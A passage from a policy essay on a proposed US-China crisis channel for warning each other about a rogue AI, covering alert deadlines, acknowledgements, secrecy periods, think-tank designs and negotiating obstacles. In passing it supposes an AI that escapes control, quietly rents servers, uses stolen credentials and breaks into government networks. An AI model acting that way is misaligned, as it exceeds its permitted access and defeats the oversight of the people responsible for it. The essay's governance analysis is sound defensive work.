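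The channel also has no public deadline for warning the other side. A time limit should run from an action that leaves a record, not from "confirmation" of a loss of control, to avoid the loophole in the International Health Regulations. For example, Washington could promise to tell Beijing no later than it asks American cloud companies to shut down their half of the servers. Analysts could argue for days about whether they had confirmed a rogue AI, but the time of that request would be clear from the record. The rule would also help the two countries shut the servers down together.

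A duty to reply might require only an acknowledgement within an hour, of the kind that Ruhl's text-based line would allow. A second message, some hours later, could report whether engineers had found anything at the addresses. Washington would need that answer to defend itself, and would also learn from it whether Beijing acts on warnings. American officials will have little reason to send another alert if they never hear what became of the first.

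The hardest omission to fix is the lack of rules on what a recipient may do with a warning, such as publishing it or using it against the sender. The two governments could agree to keep messages secret for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. This would give engineers time to work before politicians had to comment, though it would not protect a developer from blame.

### Designs on offer

The most detailed proposal for a channel comes from Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They propose a civilian, blame-free line. Because it would be voluntary, neither side would risk being accused of breaking the rules, which makes the line easier to agree on but also means it would do little to deter either side from staying silent. Their definition of an incident might also leave out an AI that was still quietly renting servers.

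The standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren recommend would complement the incident channel. Officials who met regularly could settle the threshold, compare past incidents and correct mistakes in the procedure, all of which would be hard to do well during an emergency. The dialogue that the two governments announced in September could become this forum, but Godek and Elmgren recommend a narrow agenda, and its subject is the risks and benefits of AI in general, so a meeting could easily end without any discussion of the channel.

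Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that the United States and China should talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Routine contact would let an American duty officer learn which Chinese office replies and how long it takes. The institute also has a project on CATALINK, a communications system meant to stay usable in a conflict. Such a system could help if a rogue AI had broken into the networks officials normally use.

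For the wider relationship, the Center for American Progress proposes that the two countries explore slowing the development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown might make each government less worried that a warning would help its rival, though the warning would reveal just as much. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in October considered practical steps for the dialogue.

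Each feature of a channel addresses a different reason for silence:

| Feature | Cost or doubt that it reduces |
|---|---|
| Facts only, with no attribution | The embarrassment of confessing, and the fear of starting a quarrel |
| Civilian staff | The chance that a military dispute closes the line |
| A standard form on which senders may leave boxes blank | The loss of secrets, since a blank would be normal |
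| Coverage of any model, whoever made it | The delay while analysts identify the model |
| Two levels of urgency | The fear of crying wolf |
| Regular test messages | Doubt about whether a message reaches the engineers |
| A required acknowledgement | Doubt about whether anyone has read it |
| A report on what the recipient found | Doubt about whether the recipient acts |
| Regular meetings to review incidents | The ease of hiding that a government knew and kept quiet |
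| A period of secrecy after each message | Embarrassment at home, at least for a while |

The features work better together. In the earlier decision rule, a successful warning about a real rogue AI was worth 30 units to Washington, and disclosure did 20 units of harm. Suppose analysts are 70 per cent sure of the alarm and see an even chance that Beijing will act. The warning is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 30 = 10.5 units, so silence is much better. A facts-only form that halved the harm to 10 units would make the warning barely worthwhile. Tests and acknowledgements that raised the chance of action to 80 per cent would increase the warning's value to 16.8 units, which is still less than the original harm. With both, Washington gains 6.8 units by warning. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a channel would achieve little if it had a good form but nobody reliable to answer,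 or reliable people but a poor form.

### What Beijing is likely to insist on

Two days after the summit texts appeared, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing will probably make a working channel conditional on reciprocity and a say in the threshold.

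The White House wrote that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Applied to warnings, reciprocity could mean equal duties or equal numbers of messages, and equal duties could produce very unequal numbers. If most incidents kept starting at American companies, as in 2026, Washington might send ten warnings and receive one even if China hid nothing. American officials could come to see the channel as one in which only their side admits to incidents. Judging each side by whether it reported what it knew would be fairer, but that is much harder to check.

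The second condition follows from the Starlink dispute of 2021, in which Washington relied on its own criteria for an emergency notice. Chinese negotiators will not want the same reply about a rogue AI. They would find it especially hard to accept a threshold based on American tests of a model's capability, because Washington could change the tests. Beijing refused to adopt the term "super intelligence" in its own text, which is a small sign of the same reluctance.

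A threshold based on facts that engineers in both countries can observe, such as the use of stolen credentials on a particular server, would largely meet this condition. It would also benefit Washington, which would not want Beijing alone to decide what counts as a threat to China's "AI security".

### Three objections

Some Americans fear that China will use the channel to bargain for access to chips, which the two countries still dispute. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new restrictions could strain the détente. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also describes export controls as unresolved.

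Experts disagree about whether a bargain would be bad. In Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, does not go that far but warns that a strategy that portrays China's progress as illicit will make technical safety talks harder.

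A trade of that size might make sense for a pact that limited what both countries build, but it makes little sense for an alert line, because joining would protect China's own data centres and Beijing should not need concessions to do it. A channel agreed in exchange for chips would also be fragile, since Beijing could suspend it at the next round of restrictions. Keeping export controls out of the September talks was therefore sensible, though it may not be possible for long when the same officials handle both subjects.

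Others worry that alerts will leak intelligence. A standard form reduces this risk for most of an alert's contents, but not for server addresses, so some servers will probably never be reported. The two governments should also agree in advance that a recipient may not demand to know how the sender found a server.

The recipient of an alert could also leak information by responding to it. A government might send a false alert to see which data centres its rival rushes to protect, or to make its rival take useful machines offline. The recipient can limit the damage by checking one server first and having the cloud company do the work quietly. Trying this twice would also ruin a channel that the sender might need itself.

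The last objection is that a voluntary line will go unused. Two facts support this: the Washington and Moscow centres have exchanged few discretionary messages, and China has a habit of leaving American calls unanswered. The two governments could keep the alerts voluntary but require a monthly test, an acknowledgement of every message and attendance at a review. None of these requirements would reveal a secret, and Washington would learn from a missed test that the line was dead before it had anything urgent to send.

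Washington might resist even a duty to answer test messages. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But this duty would bind only two governments and would not restrict what any company may build. An administration that proposed a "notification mechanism" in September could accept it without changing its view of global regulation.
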